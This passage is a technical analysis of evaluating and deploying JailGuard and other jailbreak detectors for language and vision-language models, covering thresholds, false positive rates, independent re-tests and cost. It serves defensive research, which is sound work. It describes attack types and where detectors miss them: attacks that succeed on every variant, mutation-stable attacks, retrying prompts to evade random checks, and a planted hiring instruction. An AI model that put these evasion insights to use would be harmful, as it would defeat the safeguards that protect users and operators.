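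JailGuard flags any input that the model refuses all eight times, whatever its score, so a harmless request refused this way is a false positive at every threshold θ. If the model refuses 0.3% of harmless requests this way, no threshold can bring the FPR below 0.3%. The simplest way to account for these requests when setting θ is to give them an infinite score before sorting. An operator may prefer to leave them out and count only the refusals that the detector adds.

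Hu and colleagues took their harmless queries from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They removed toxic and incomplete queries, set aside 100 for testing and chose the threshold on the rest. Using a separate test set is good practice, but 100 queries are too few to confirm a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. If the detector flags five of them, the true FPR could be between about 1.6% and 11.3%. Removing toxic queries probably also makes the FPR look lower than it would be in use, because real users write rude and alarming messages without attempting a jailbreak.

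A threshold set on an unsuitable sample can make a detector flag most harmless inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared JailGuard with a perplexity filter and, following earlier work, set the filter's threshold using AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests in plain English. They used the highest perplexity found in any window of ten word pieces in those requests, which was 1.51, and the filter flagged 94.2% of the harmless texts in their data. The requests in AdvBench are short and similar to one another, so they probably poorly represent the varied texts that real users send.

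Fixing the FPR and then maximising recall is also the standard approach in statistical testing. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that recall at a given FPR is highest when a test flags the inputs whose likelihood ratio is high enough. This ratio is the probability of seeing such an input among attacks divided by the probability of seeing it among harmless inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* uses the lemma to justify its detectors, which measure whether the target model's internal state is closer to known attacks or to known harmless inputs. A single threshold makes the best use of JailGuard's divergence score only if the likelihood ratio rises with the divergence, and the results for random masking suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

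The same paper states that an operator can set θ for an FPR below 1% regardless of the mix in the test data, and that recall would remain high because the AUROC of one of its detectors is close to 99%. The first claim is correct, but the second does not follow from the AUROC alone, because a detector that detected no jailbreaks at FPRs below 1% and all of them above it would also have an AUROC of 99%. Real curves are rarely so extreme, but the operator still has to measure recall at the chosen FPR. In the paper's main results, the threshold maximises a mixture of balanced accuracy and F1, two measures that weigh recall heavily. With that threshold, the best detector on the vision-language model LLaVA had an AUROC of 98.6% and an FPR of 15.2%.

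### How many harmless inputs it takes

Establishing a low FPR takes many harmless inputs. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n independent harmless inputs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so an operator who sees no false alarm in 300 inputs can be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without a false alarm. In general, if n inputs produce no false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about 3 / n.

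The same numbers hold if the operator uses the sample to set θ, by placing it just above the highest score. This makes the threshold depend on a single extreme input, though, which is unstable and often costs a lot of recall. A larger sample leaves room for a few false alarms at the same level of confidence:

| False alarms allowed in the sample | Inputs needed for FPR below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.05% |
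|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 4 | 915 | 9,200 | 18,400 |

At N = 8, testing 3,000 inputs takes 24,000 model calls. Most public test sets are too small to confirm a very low FPR. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of jailbreak safeguards, uses the FPR to measure how much safeguards disrupt ordinary users. It tests 805 prompts from AlpacaEval and 1,000 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the AlpacaEval prompts, that would show only that its FPR on such prompts is below about 0.4%.

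The calculation assumes the inputs are independent. Three thousand messages from 30 people provide much less information than one message from each of 3,000 people, because one user's requests tend to resemble each other. Sampling one message per user avoids most of this problem.

Real traffic also contains attacks. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 inputs would include about three, probably with high scores. Treating them as harmless would raise θ and let similar attacks through. The operator needs to check only the highest-scoring inputs by hand, since the rest don't affect the threshold.

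Conformal calibration is a way of choosing θ that makes a precise promise for a sample of any size. It assumes only that future harmless inputs are like the ones in the sample, in the sense that any order of all of them would be equally likely. It needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, which suits the divergence score because nobody has a good model of its distribution. For each new input, the method computes

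p = (1 + number of sample scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

and flags the input if p is no greater than the tolerable FPR. If 12 of 999 harmless inputs scored at least as high as the new one, p is 13 / 1,000, or 1.3%, and the input passes at a limit of 1%. The 1 in each part of the fraction corrects for the finite sample. It also means that a limit of 1% requires at least 99 inputs and a limit of 0.1% at least 999. With fewer, the method never flags anything.

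The promise is about the average over many possible samples. A particular sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. The following calculation compares three ways of setting θ for a limit of 1% with 1,000 harmless inputs:

| Method | θ goes just above | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | the 11th-highest score | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal calibration | the 10th-highest score | 1.0% | 46% |
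| 95% confidence | the 5th-highest score | 0.5% | 3% |

At this sample size, the conformal correction moves the threshold by one input. Conformal calibration is enough for an operator who only needs the FPR to be roughly on target, but one who has promised customers an FPR below 1% needs the last method, which lowers recall somewhat.

### What deployed safeguards achieve

The best public point of comparison is Anthropic's two papers on constitutional classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. Their synthetic training examples are generated from a written set of rules. The classifiers guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

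*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the safeguard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, equivalent to 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this increase as one of the factors that had limited the earlier system's deployment. The newer system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in shadow deployment, in which a safeguard processes real traffic but its verdicts do not affect users.

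This kind of flag rate includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the FPR can hardly be higher than 0.05%. JailGuard's 13.8% FPR on text is about 36 times the older figure and 277 times the newer one. With an FPR of 0.05% and JailGuard's recall on images, the 100,000 inputs in the earlier example would produce 88 true alarms and 50 false alarms, instead of 20,600 false alarms.

The comparison is unfair to JailGuard in some ways. The classifiers cover a narrow range of topics that few people ask about, and they cannot produce most of the false alarms on harmless brainstorming or blurred photographs. Unlike JailGuard, they need training data and do not cover hijacking attacks. Still, the figures are a guide to what a large service considers acceptable. A false positive rate of 1%, which would be a great improvement for JailGuard, is 20 times the rate Cunningham and colleagues report.

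Both papers fixed the false positive rate (FPR) before looking at recall. In the first, the team tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The FPR could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and by at most five percentage points on OR-Bench. On single-turn WildChat queries, it could be at most 5%. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their first systems to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

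### Separate thresholds for different inputs

JailGuard uses a separate threshold for each of two kinds of input, but the scores of harmless inputs also depend on the task. Using the same threshold for every task therefore causes more false alarms on tasks with short answers or open-ended requests.

Calibrating each task separately would hold them all to the same limit, such as an FPR of 1%. Each task then needs its own sample, so ten tasks at 95% confidence require at least 3,000 harmless inputs instead of 300. Conformal calibration makes the result easy to use because a p-value of 0.5% means the same thing for a label-reading request and a short story, even if their divergence scores are very different.

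If the threshold depends on the task, attackers will look for the task with the highest one and imitate its wording, as they would with a filter for open-ended requests. It is safer to choose the threshold using properties that the operator controls, such as which product feature the request came through, whether a text comes from the user or a web page, and the maximum length of the answer. Recall will also be lower for tasks with noisy answers, since an attack has to stand out from more variation. An operator might accept this for a slogan generator and add another kind of safeguard elsewhere.

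### Recalibrating after a change

A threshold fits only the configuration it was set on, because the scores change with the target model, its instructions, the sampling temperature, the mutators, the vectors that represent the answers and, as shown earlier, N. Zhang and colleagues describe JailGuard's settings as model-specific and advise users to tune them on their own system before deployment.

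The re-test on newer vision-language models used the default thresholds, which gave JailGuard an FPR of 35.3% on LLaVA and 51.9% on Qwen2.5-VL. A new threshold could have lowered both rates to any chosen level, but it would not have improved how well the scores separate attacks from benign queries. On Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC was 44.0%, so a threshold strict enough for an FPR of 1% would probably have missed most attacks.

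Before switching to a new version of the target model, an operator should rerun the stored harmless inputs on it and set a new threshold θ. The operator should also recheck the attacks, since some will no longer work on the new version.

Providers of hosted models sometimes change them without much notice, so it also helps to track the share of inputs that the detector flags each day. Because attacks are rare, this share is close to the FPR, and no one has to label the inputs to measure it. A service that checks 10,000 inputs a day at an FPR of 1% should see about 100 flags, usually between 80 and 120. A jump to 150 means the model, the users or the number of attacks has changed, and reading a few dozen flagged inputs will usually show which.

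### What happens after a flag

The tolerable false positive rate depends on what the detector does with a flagged input. Blocking the input requires a very low rate, but sending it to a second check does not. Cunningham and colleagues use a small classifier to examine all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. They set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and the larger classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate low.

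JailGuard's default thresholds would make more sense in the first role, since flagging 13.8% of harmless texts is not far from the 10% in that system. Suppose a second check clears 99% of the harmless texts that JailGuard flags and confirms 90% of the attacks. The combined FPR is then 0.14% and the recall 77.5%. For 100,000 texts with 100 attacks, this gives about 77 true alarms and 138 false ones. The second check's two rates must be measured on inputs that JailGuard has flagged, because these are harder than average. If both checks have to agree before the service blocks an input, their order doesn't affect the result. It does greatly affect the amount of compute, and JailGuard's eight model calls are a lot for a first stage.

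The second check should look for something other than differences between answers, or it will repeat the first one's mistakes. A judge that reads the target model's answer for harmful content would clear the guesses at a blurred CAPTCHA, but it would also clear hijacking attacks that plant a harmless task. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an planted instruction makes a program for screening job applications answer "Hire him" whatever the résumé contains. For text from outside sources, the judge has to check whether the answer does the task the user or operator set.

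A service can also use two thresholds on the same score. It immediately blocks inputs above the higher threshold, calibrated to an FPR of perhaps 0.1%, and sends those between the two to the second check. This saves a call on the clearest attacks.

Human review is practical only after the automatic checks have removed most false alarms. At one minute per input, the 20,700 flags in the image example would take a reviewer 345 hours to read, and 234 of every 235 would be harmless. The 215 or so flags left by the cascade in the text example would take less than four hours. Review is usually too slow to decide whether to answer a waiting user, but it can correct mistakes afterwards and provide labelled examples for the next calibration. It also requires employees to read private messages, most of them from people who have done nothing wrong.

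Operators that act only against accounts with several flags should review those accounts more closely rather than suspend them automatically. At an FPR of 1%, a user who sends 20 harmless requests would get five or more flags less than once in 500,000 cases if the flags were independent. But they aren't independent, and a blind user who photographs labels every day would collect flags much faster than this calculation suggests.

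## Testing a detector on other models and data

Zhang and colleagues measured JailGuard's error rates on two models from 2023, using data they collected themselves. Two other teams have since tested the detector on newer vision-language models, where it did considerably worse. Both teams were introducing their own detectors and had little reason to tune JailGuard, so their results should be read with some caution.

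### The re-test on three newer models

The December 2025 re-test in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* uses both text and images. The harmless items are 450 VizWiz photographs with questions, 300 texts from the FigTxt collection, and 250 texts from XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous. The attacks are 350 FigTxt texts, 200 unsafe counterparts from XSTest, 200 images with computed pixel changes, and 150 FigStep images, which show the harmful request as drawn text.

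The paper describes the split as even, but these counts add up to 1,000 harmless items and 900 attacks. By calculation, JailGuard's accuracy is consistent with an even split on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 and with about 54% attacks on LLaVA. The discrepancy does not affect the figures below, because recall, FPR and AUROC don't depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless inputs.

The researchers ran JailGuard with its default settings. The table compares it with four detectors that examine the target model's internal state. GradSafe checks whether an input produces gradients (the numbers that training would use to adjust the model) like those of known unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations. KCD and MCD, the researchers' own detectors, compare the internal state an input produces with the states produced by known attacks and known harmless inputs. For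 these two, the table gives the model layer with the highest AUROC.

| Detector | LLaVA: recall | FPR | AUROC | Qwen2.5-VL: recall | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 86.0% | 35.3% | 77.8% | 64.1% | 51.9% | 44.0% |
| GradSafe | 96.9% | 64.9% | 75.4% | 85.1% | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9% | 16.8% | 90.1% | 85.4% | 37.3% | 79.9% |
| KCD | 94.1% | 10.1% | 97.7% | 96.1% | 17.8% | 96.3% |
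| MCD | 97.2% | 15.2% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 24.2% | 98.1% |

On LLaVA, JailGuard caught about as many attacks as in its original test but raised many more false alarms. At its original FPRs, it would have flagged about 169 of the 1,000 harmless items (calculated), but it flagged 353 on LLaVA and 519 on Qwen2.5-VL. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL was 44.0%, slightly worse than guessing, because a random harmless input had a higher divergence score than a random attack 56% of the time. On InternVL3, JailGuard had a recall of 60.0%, an FPR of 21.6% and an AUROC of 76.2%, close to its AUROC on LLaVA.

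KCD and MCD had advantages in this comparison because the researchers trained them on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples and set their thresholds on a held-out part of those data. JailGuard used no training data and kept thresholds chosen for other models. KCD and MCD also need examples of roughly the right kind, and they failed on attacks that escalate over several turns until the researchers added five to ten training examples. HiddenDetect and GradSafe are the fairer comparison, since neither needs a large training set. HiddenDetect separated attacks from harmless inputs better than JailGuard on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and about equally well on InternVL3 (an AUROC of 75.9%). GradSafe did better than JailGuard on Qwen2.5-VL and on InternVL3, where its AUROC was 80.2%, but not on LLaVA.

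### Attacks that always work and attacks that never do

The researchers investigated the poor result on Qwen2.5-VL and attribute many false alarms to rotated VizWiz photographs, as described earlier. They say the low recall comes from attacks that succeed on every variant and attacks that the model refuses on nearly every variant. In both cases the answers are similar, so the divergence stays low.

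In one example of repeated success, a FigTxt prompt asks for ways to predict personality traits from a person's facial features, and Qwen2.5-VL complied with all three published versions. The request isn't surrounded by role-play or a strange string of characters that a mutator could break. Many FigStep images jailbroke LLaVA every time. The researchers give images with computed pixel changes as the opposite case, and Qwen2.5-VL mostly refused those.

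A simple model shows why the divergence score fails at both extremes. Suppose each of the eight variants of an attack independently has the same chance of being refused. The second column gives the chance that the batch contains both refusals and harmful answers, a mix the divergence score can detect. The third column adds the chance that all eight variants are refused, which JailGuard's all-refusals rule catches.

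| Chance that one variant draws a refusal | Mixed batch | Mixed batch or eight refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 57.0% | above 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | above 99.9% |

The divergence score therefore works best on a model that refuses some mutated versions of an attack and answers others. Better safety training makes refusals more frequent, so a detector on a well-trained model depends mostly on the all-refusals rule. The researchers likewise write that JailGuard's performance depends heavily on how safe the tested model already is, and warn that their configuration might not be optimal.

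The re-test may have omitted the all-refusals rule. JailGuard missed 35.9% of the attacks on Qwen2.5-VL. The rule would catch any of these misses that were batches of eight refusals, but the paper does not report how many were. Recall with the rule could therefore be anywhere from 64.1% to 100%. The rule can only add flags, so the FPR on Qwen2.5-VL with the rule would still be at least 51.9%.

The researchers say a missed attack is harmless if the model refuses it consistently. This is true only if the model also refuses the unaltered input, since a fragile pixel attack can fail on all eight variants while the original picture still works. A tester therefore has to send the unaltered input as well.

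### Labelling by success or by intent

Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on their target models. The re-test instead takes its labels from the source collections, and its paper doesn't describe checking whether each attack works on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3. Its 200 unsafe XSTest prompts are plain harmful questions, which a model with good safety training should refuse without a detector. Because these prompts are labelled by intent, any that the detector lets through count as missed attacks, even if the model refuses them.

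Wang and colleagues distinguish two measures in their review of safeguards. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that get past both the safeguard and the model's own refusals and produce a harmful answer. The *pass guardrail rate* is the share that the safeguard lets through, whatever the model then does.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a model that refuses 600 of them and answers 400. The detector flags 340 of the answered prompts and 60 of the refused ones. Its recall is 85% if the tester labels prompts by success and 40% if by intent. The pass guardrail rate is 60%. The attack success rate falls from 40% without the detector to 6% with it. The 6% figure matters most to an operator who wants to prevent harmful answers, but one who wants to find the people attempting attacks needs the recall by intent.

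Labelling by intent also favours detectors that recognise harmful topics in the model's internal state, because they get credit for flagging prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Labelling by success can instead favour JailGuard. If a tester tries each attack once and keeps the ones that work, the selection includes attacks that succeed only some of the time, and these produce the mixed batches of answers that a divergence score detects.

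Keeping only the successful attacks also changes the test set from model to model, because an image that jailbreaks LLaVA may fail on Qwen2.5-VL. Recall figures for two models then cover different attacks. Measuring the attack success rate on the same full list of attacks for every model avoids this.

### Other independent comparisons

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran JailGuard with eight variants per input on the vision-language models LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. They applied each of four attack methods to 400 unsafe questions and used the published data for a fifth, HADES. They do not describe removing failed attacks. They also tested each detector on two sets of 400 harmless inputs, both from image-understanding benchmarks. The table gives JailGuard's averages over the five attacks.

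| Target model | AUROC, SEED-Bench as harmless data | AUROC, MM-Vet2 as harmless data | Recall at 1% FPR, SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 72.9% | 48.1% | 11.0% |
| CogVLM | 73.7% | 60.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.6% | 41.8% | 1.5% |

The attacks are the same in both AUROC columns, so the 25-point drop on LLaVA comes entirely from the choice of harmless inputs. The results on Qwen2.5-VL match the re-test's finding that JailGuard's score is close to guessing on this model, and they also support the explanation about pixel attacks. Against the published pixel-change method used in the re-test, JailGuard's AUROC was 53.6% on Qwen2.5-VL, 72.3% on LLaVA and 90.2% on CogVLM.

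Results also vary by attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC was 70.0% against JOOD, which changes inputs into forms unlike the model's training data, and 26.6% against MML, which encrypts the request and has the model decode it. An AUROC of 26.6% means that a randomly chosen MML attack usually scored lower than a randomly chosen harmless question.

CIDER, another detector that needs no access to the model's internal state, removes noise from the image and checks how the image's similarity to the text changes. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, its average AUROC was 45.1% on LLaVA, 61.6% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.8% on CogVLM. At an FPR of 1%, its recall was between 1.3% and 4.2%. CIDER was designed for images with computed noise, so it probably has little to detect when the attack is in the layout or wording. However, on LLaVA and CogVLM it also did badly against the pixel attacks.

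GradSafe and JailGuard had almost identical AUROCs on LLaVA (73.0% for GradSafe), but at an FPR of 1%, GradSafe caught 56.8% of the attacks and JailGuard 11.0%. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would find GradSafe useful and JailGuard nearly useless, a difference the AUROCs don't show. GradSafe's AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL also differed between the two papers. It was 72.0% in the re-test and 95.3% here, probably because the data differ, so a ranking of detectors from one test set may not hold on another.

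Liang and colleagues also set thresholds in advance. They ran each detector on MOAT, a benchmark with about 200 harmless items, and chose the threshold that would flag 10% of them. They then report F1, which combines precision and recall. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f), where r is the recall and f the FPR. JailGuard's F1 against HADES on LLaVA was 0.267. If the FPR on SEED-Bench had been the intended 10%, recall would have been 16.9%. But JailGuard already caught 19.3% of these attacks at an FPR of 1%, and recall cannot fall as the FPR rises. The true FPR was therefore almost certainly below 1%, with a recall of about 10% averaged over the five attacks. On Qwen2.5-VL, the same calculation gives an FPR above 1%. The same procedure for choosing thresholds thus produced very different error rates on new harmless data.

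For text models, the closest evidence concerns SmoothLLM, which sends the model altered copies of a query and counts refusals. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a new detector on six open models and four groups of attacks. The new detector adds a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." to the input and measures how confident the model is in the first token of its answer. Over the 24 combinations of model and attack group, AUROC averaged 68.5% for SmoothLLM and 89.0% for the new detector (both calculated).

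SmoothLLM's results depended strongly on the target model. Against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, its AUROC was 83.6% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 51.2% on Vicuna of the same size. Against requests written in cipher, its AUROC was 91.0% on the same Llama 2 model and between 50% and 55% on the other five models. SmoothLLM was the only detector in the main comparison that queried the model with several altered copies, so these figures do not apply directly to JailGuard's divergence score.

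### A test protocol

The results of these tests differ mostly because of choices that a builder can make in advance and write down. The following protocol is for one detector on one target model.

1. **Fix the configuration.** Record the model version, its instructions, the temperature, the mutators, N, the vectors and the list of refusal phrases. State whether the all-refusals rule is on. Store every answer, so that the scores can be recomputed with and without the rule, or with a simple count of refusals, at no further cost in model calls.

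2. **Collect varied harmless data.** Start with the service's own traffic. Add open-ended requests, questions with short answers, unclear photographs, and safe requests that sound harmful, such as those in XSTest. Leave out anything that played a part in choosing the mutators or the threshold.

3. **Label the attacks by testing them.** Send each unaltered attack to the target model ten times and have a judge or a person check the answers. Record the number of successes. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but a single try would usually miss it. Report recall separately for attacks that work always, sometimes and never, and report the attack success rate with and without the detector.

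4. **Repeat the whole check.** Run the detector at least five times on the same inputs, with new mutations and new answers each time. Report the average, the spread and the share of inputs whose verdict changes.

5. **Report recall at a fixed FPR.** Set the threshold on one half of the harmless data for an FPR of 1%, and for 0.1% if the sample is large enough. Measure both recall and the actual FPR on data from the other half.

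6. **Break the results down by source.** Give the FPR for each kind of harmless input and the recall for each kind of attack, with the number of items.

Detectors other than JailGuard also need varied harmless data. The re-test also covers JailDAM, a detector that learns what harmless inputs look like and flags anything unusual. When the harmless test data resembled its training data, JailDAM had a precision of 94.9%. When the researchers added harmless medical images and plain text instructions, precision fell to 56.9%, while recall fell only from 97.6% to 94.5%. On average, the medical images scored higher than the attacks.

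Repeated runs matter because JailGuard picks its mutators at random and the model usually samples its answers. The re-test ran KCD and MCD 20 times with different random seeds, and KCD's FPR on LLaVA averaged 10.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. The JailGuard paper gives a single figure per model and no spread. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, each on a random 80% of the test data. Any two such subsets share about 80% of their items, so the spread across the five runs understates how much the results would change on new data.

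The spread also affects security, because an attacker can resend the same prompt. If the detector flags a working attack 86% of the time and each check is independent, the attack has a 78% chance of getting past it at least once in ten attempts. If the verdict is the same every time, retrying doesn't help. Average recall is 86% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs on the same prompts.

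Small samples make recall at a low FPR hard to measure precisely. The comparison by Liang and colleagues used 400 harmless inputs, so an FPR of 1% amounts to four false alarms, and the true FPR at that threshold could be anywhere between about 0.3% and 2.5%. The recall of 1.5% on Qwen2.5-VL would remain very low even with a fairly large error in the threshold, but a difference of a few points between two detectors would be weak evidence that one is better.

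The attack set should also include attacks optimised to stay stable under the detector's own mutations, because these lower recall.

An overall AUROC can hide large differences between sources. It is the average of the AUROCs for each pairing of one harmless source with one kind of attack, weighted by the number of item pairs in each. In the re-test's data, VizWiz photographs are 45% of the harmless items. If they all had higher divergence scores than every attack on Qwen2.5-VL, their AUROC would be zero, and JailGuard would need an AUROC of 80% on the harmless texts to reach the overall 44.0%. If JailGuard did equally well on photographs and texts, its AUROC would be 44% for both. The published figures are compatible with both cases, but an operator of a text-only service could consider the detector in the first and should reject it in the second.

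## Latency, tokens and memory in deployment

JailGuard collects eight answers from the target model before the user gets one. Generating them takes extra time and money, and also memory if the operator runs the model. Most of these resources go to checking harmless inputs, since most inputs are harmless.

### JailGuard's published figures

Zhang and colleagues' cost figures came from the records of their main experiments. The target model took 1 to 2 seconds on average to answer one variant, and each variant used about 450 paid tokens. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) A check at N = 8 uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about $0.01 at GPT-3.5 prices.

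An ordinary answer at the same rate costs about an eighth of a cent. A service with a million requests a day would therefore pay about $1,250 a day for its answers and another $10,000 for the checks. Calibration costs much less. Running the detector once on 3,000 harmless inputs, which can be enough to show an FPR below 0.1%, would cost about $30.

The memory figures come from a simulation on MiniGPT-4, which takes up 15.68 GB. Each additional input (one image and one instruction) adds 0.49 GB, and eight add 3.95 GB, or 25.2%. By calculation from these figures, the remaining 8.3 GB on a 24 GB graphics card would hold 16 ordinary requests at once but only two checks of eight inputs each. Most of the additional memory probably holds the values the model stores for each token it reads or writes, so longer inputs and answers would need more than 0.49 GB each.

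Zhang and colleagues also estimate that a whole check takes 1 to 2 seconds, assuming that the operator has access to the model's underlying interface and generates all eight answers in one batch. They based the estimate on the time for single answers, because their experiments simulated the batch by calling the model repeatedly. If the eight queries ran one after another, a check would take 8 to 16 seconds.

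### The cost as a formula

The cost of handling one input is

M + N · (I + O) + S + (1 − f) · (I + O)

where M is the cost of making the variants, I the cost of processing one input, O the cost of generating one answer, S the cost of scoring, and f the share of inputs that the detector flags. The last term is the real answer, which a flagged input doesn't get. With the published FPR of 13.8%, a harmless text costs 8.86 answers on average.

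M is close to zero for mutators that insert characters or blur a picture, but it is larger for translation. JailGuard's default mixture translates 24% of the text variants into another language and back, an average of 3.8 translations per check. If a language model does the translating, M is almost half the inference cost of answering the variants. The translations also have to finish before the target model can start on those variants. S is tiny unless the operator replaces the divergence score with a language model as judge.

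### The slowest answer sets the wait

The formula gives the same total however the queries run, but the user's wait can vary a lot. Suppose the model takes 1.4 seconds for the original input and 1.2, 1.4, 1.1, 1.6, 1.3, 1.5, 1.2 and 4.0 seconds for the eight variants.

| How the queries run | Wait for the check | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 13.3 s | 14.7 s |
| All eight at once, then the original | 4.0 s | 5.4 s |
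| All eight and the original at once | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

JailGuard needs all eight answers for its table of similarities, so one slow answer delays the whole check. In this example, the average answer takes 1.7 seconds, but the check takes 4.0. If one answer in 20 takes longer than 4 seconds, and the delays are independent, 34% of batches of eight contain at least one such answer, compared with 19% of batches of four.

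Operators who run the model themselves can put the variants in one batch on the same hardware, which takes the memory described above and usually slows each answer a little. Customers of a hosted model can send eight separate requests at the same time. They pay for every token rather than for memory, and they may reach the provider's limit on requests per minute.

Batching shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. If each user's original request runs alongside the eight variants, a server with room for 90 requests at a time can serve only ten users at once, compared with 90 without the detector. The estimate of 1 to 2 seconds therefore holds only while the server has spare capacity. Otherwise, users also wait in a queue.

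Sending the original query at the same time as the mutated ones saves the user 1.4 seconds in the example. But the operator then also pays for the real answers to flagged inputs and has to hold back every answer until the check finishes. Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a user might see the first words after half a second without the detector, but only after 4 seconds with it.

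### Long inputs, long answers and reasoning models

JailGuard's figure of 450 tokens per variant is for short questions and answers. The next table uses assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, because providers usually charge more for output.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | One answer | Check at N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 200 | 250 | $0.0015 | $0.012 |
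| Question about a long document | 20,000 | 250 | $0.021 | $0.17 |
| Short question to a reasoning model | 200 | 5,000 | $0.025 | $0.20 |

The check costs eight times as much as the answer in every row. That hardly matters for a short question, but it can make the other two services unaffordable.

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Providers generally charge for these steps as output, even if the customer never sees them. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a short answer of 250 tokens takes 5 seconds, and a reasoning model's answer of 5,000 tokens takes 100 seconds. The length of the reasoning also varies between runs. If one of the eight variants leads the model to write 9,000 tokens, the check takes three minutes. *JailGuard* has no measurements for reasoning models.

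An attacker can use the detector to increase the operator's costs. A prompt that asks for the longest possible answer makes the model write eight or nine such answers, whether or not JailGuard flags the prompt. Per-user usage limits should therefore count the variants too, and answers to the variants should have a maximum length.

### Cheaper checks and what they do to accuracy

Reducing the number of variants from N = 8 to N = 4 halves a check's token and memory use on MiniGPT-4, to about 1,800 tokens and 2 GB. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but the operator has to set a new threshold.

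JailGuard compares the answers to eight mutated copies of a query and then sends the original. An operator could instead compare the answers to seven mutated copies and the original, and give the user the original's answer if the input passes. This takes eight answers instead of about nine. It may also improve recall on fragile attacks, because when only the original works, the batch contains one harmful answer among refusals, which is the pattern the score detects best. The operator has to recalibrate the threshold, because including an unaltered copy changes the distribution of scores.

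SmoothLLM avoids the final call in another way, by returning one of the answers to the altered copies. That answer can be worse for a harmless user. Chen and colleagues measured how far defenses change the meaning of Llama 2's answers to harmless prompts, and found that SmoothLLM's answers had a similarity of only 0.68 to the ordinary ones.

A refusal usually shows in the first sentence, so the detector may not need the full answer. Limiting answers to 50 output tokens cuts the cost of checking the short question in the table from $0.012 to $0.0036. It also caps the generation time of the slowest answer at one second, if the model produces 50 tokens per second. For the long document, the limit saves only 5%, because nearly all the cost comes from reading the input.

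Truncating answers to save tokens removes the harmful part of an answer that begins with a refusal, so only the all-refusals rule could still catch a prefix-injection attack. Short answers also score higher than long ones for the same difference in wording, so the old threshold no longer fits. With reasoning models, a limit on total output cuts off the reasoning before the answer begins. Switching off reasoning for the variants would avoid this, but the detector would then test a model that behaves differently from the one that answers the user.

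**Reusing computation.** When several requests begin with the same text, a server can process that text once and store the result. This is called prefix caching, and it leaves the answers unchanged apart from rounding. If an operator puts 3,000 tokens of instructions before each 200-token question, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input for eight variants costs as much as 4,000 ordinary tokens instead of 25,600.

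Prefix caching saves computation only up to the first token that differs. JailGuard's random insertion changes 0.5% of characters, so the first change comes after about 200 characters on average, or roughly 50 tokens, and almost none of a 20,000-token document can be reused. A translated variant differs from its first word. Each altered image must be processed from the beginning, as must any text that follows it. Operators can reuse more by placing trusted material first and mutating only what comes from users or outside sources. Leaving part of an untrusted document unaltered would also save money, but an attacker could hide the attack in that part.

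Storing verdicts is also worthwhile because a web page submitted by thousands of users then needs only one check. Stored verdicts stop an attacker from getting a prompt through by resending it unchanged until the random mutations happen to miss it, although changing one character triggers a new check.

Zhang and colleagues expect that using a much weaker model for the variants, such as GPT-2 in place of GPT-3.5, would cause many false alarms, because it would give unpredictable and meaningless answers to complex prompts and react more strongly to small changes. They didn't measure this effect.

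Running the variants on a smaller model would probably lower recall too, because the detector needs to test whether mutation makes the attack fail on the target model. Computed noise in a picture often works only on the model the attacker optimised it for. A different model may be unaffected by the noise in all eight variants and describe the picture, so the answers agree and the attack passes. If the smaller model has had no safety training, it may comply with every variant, and the attack would again pass because the answers agree.

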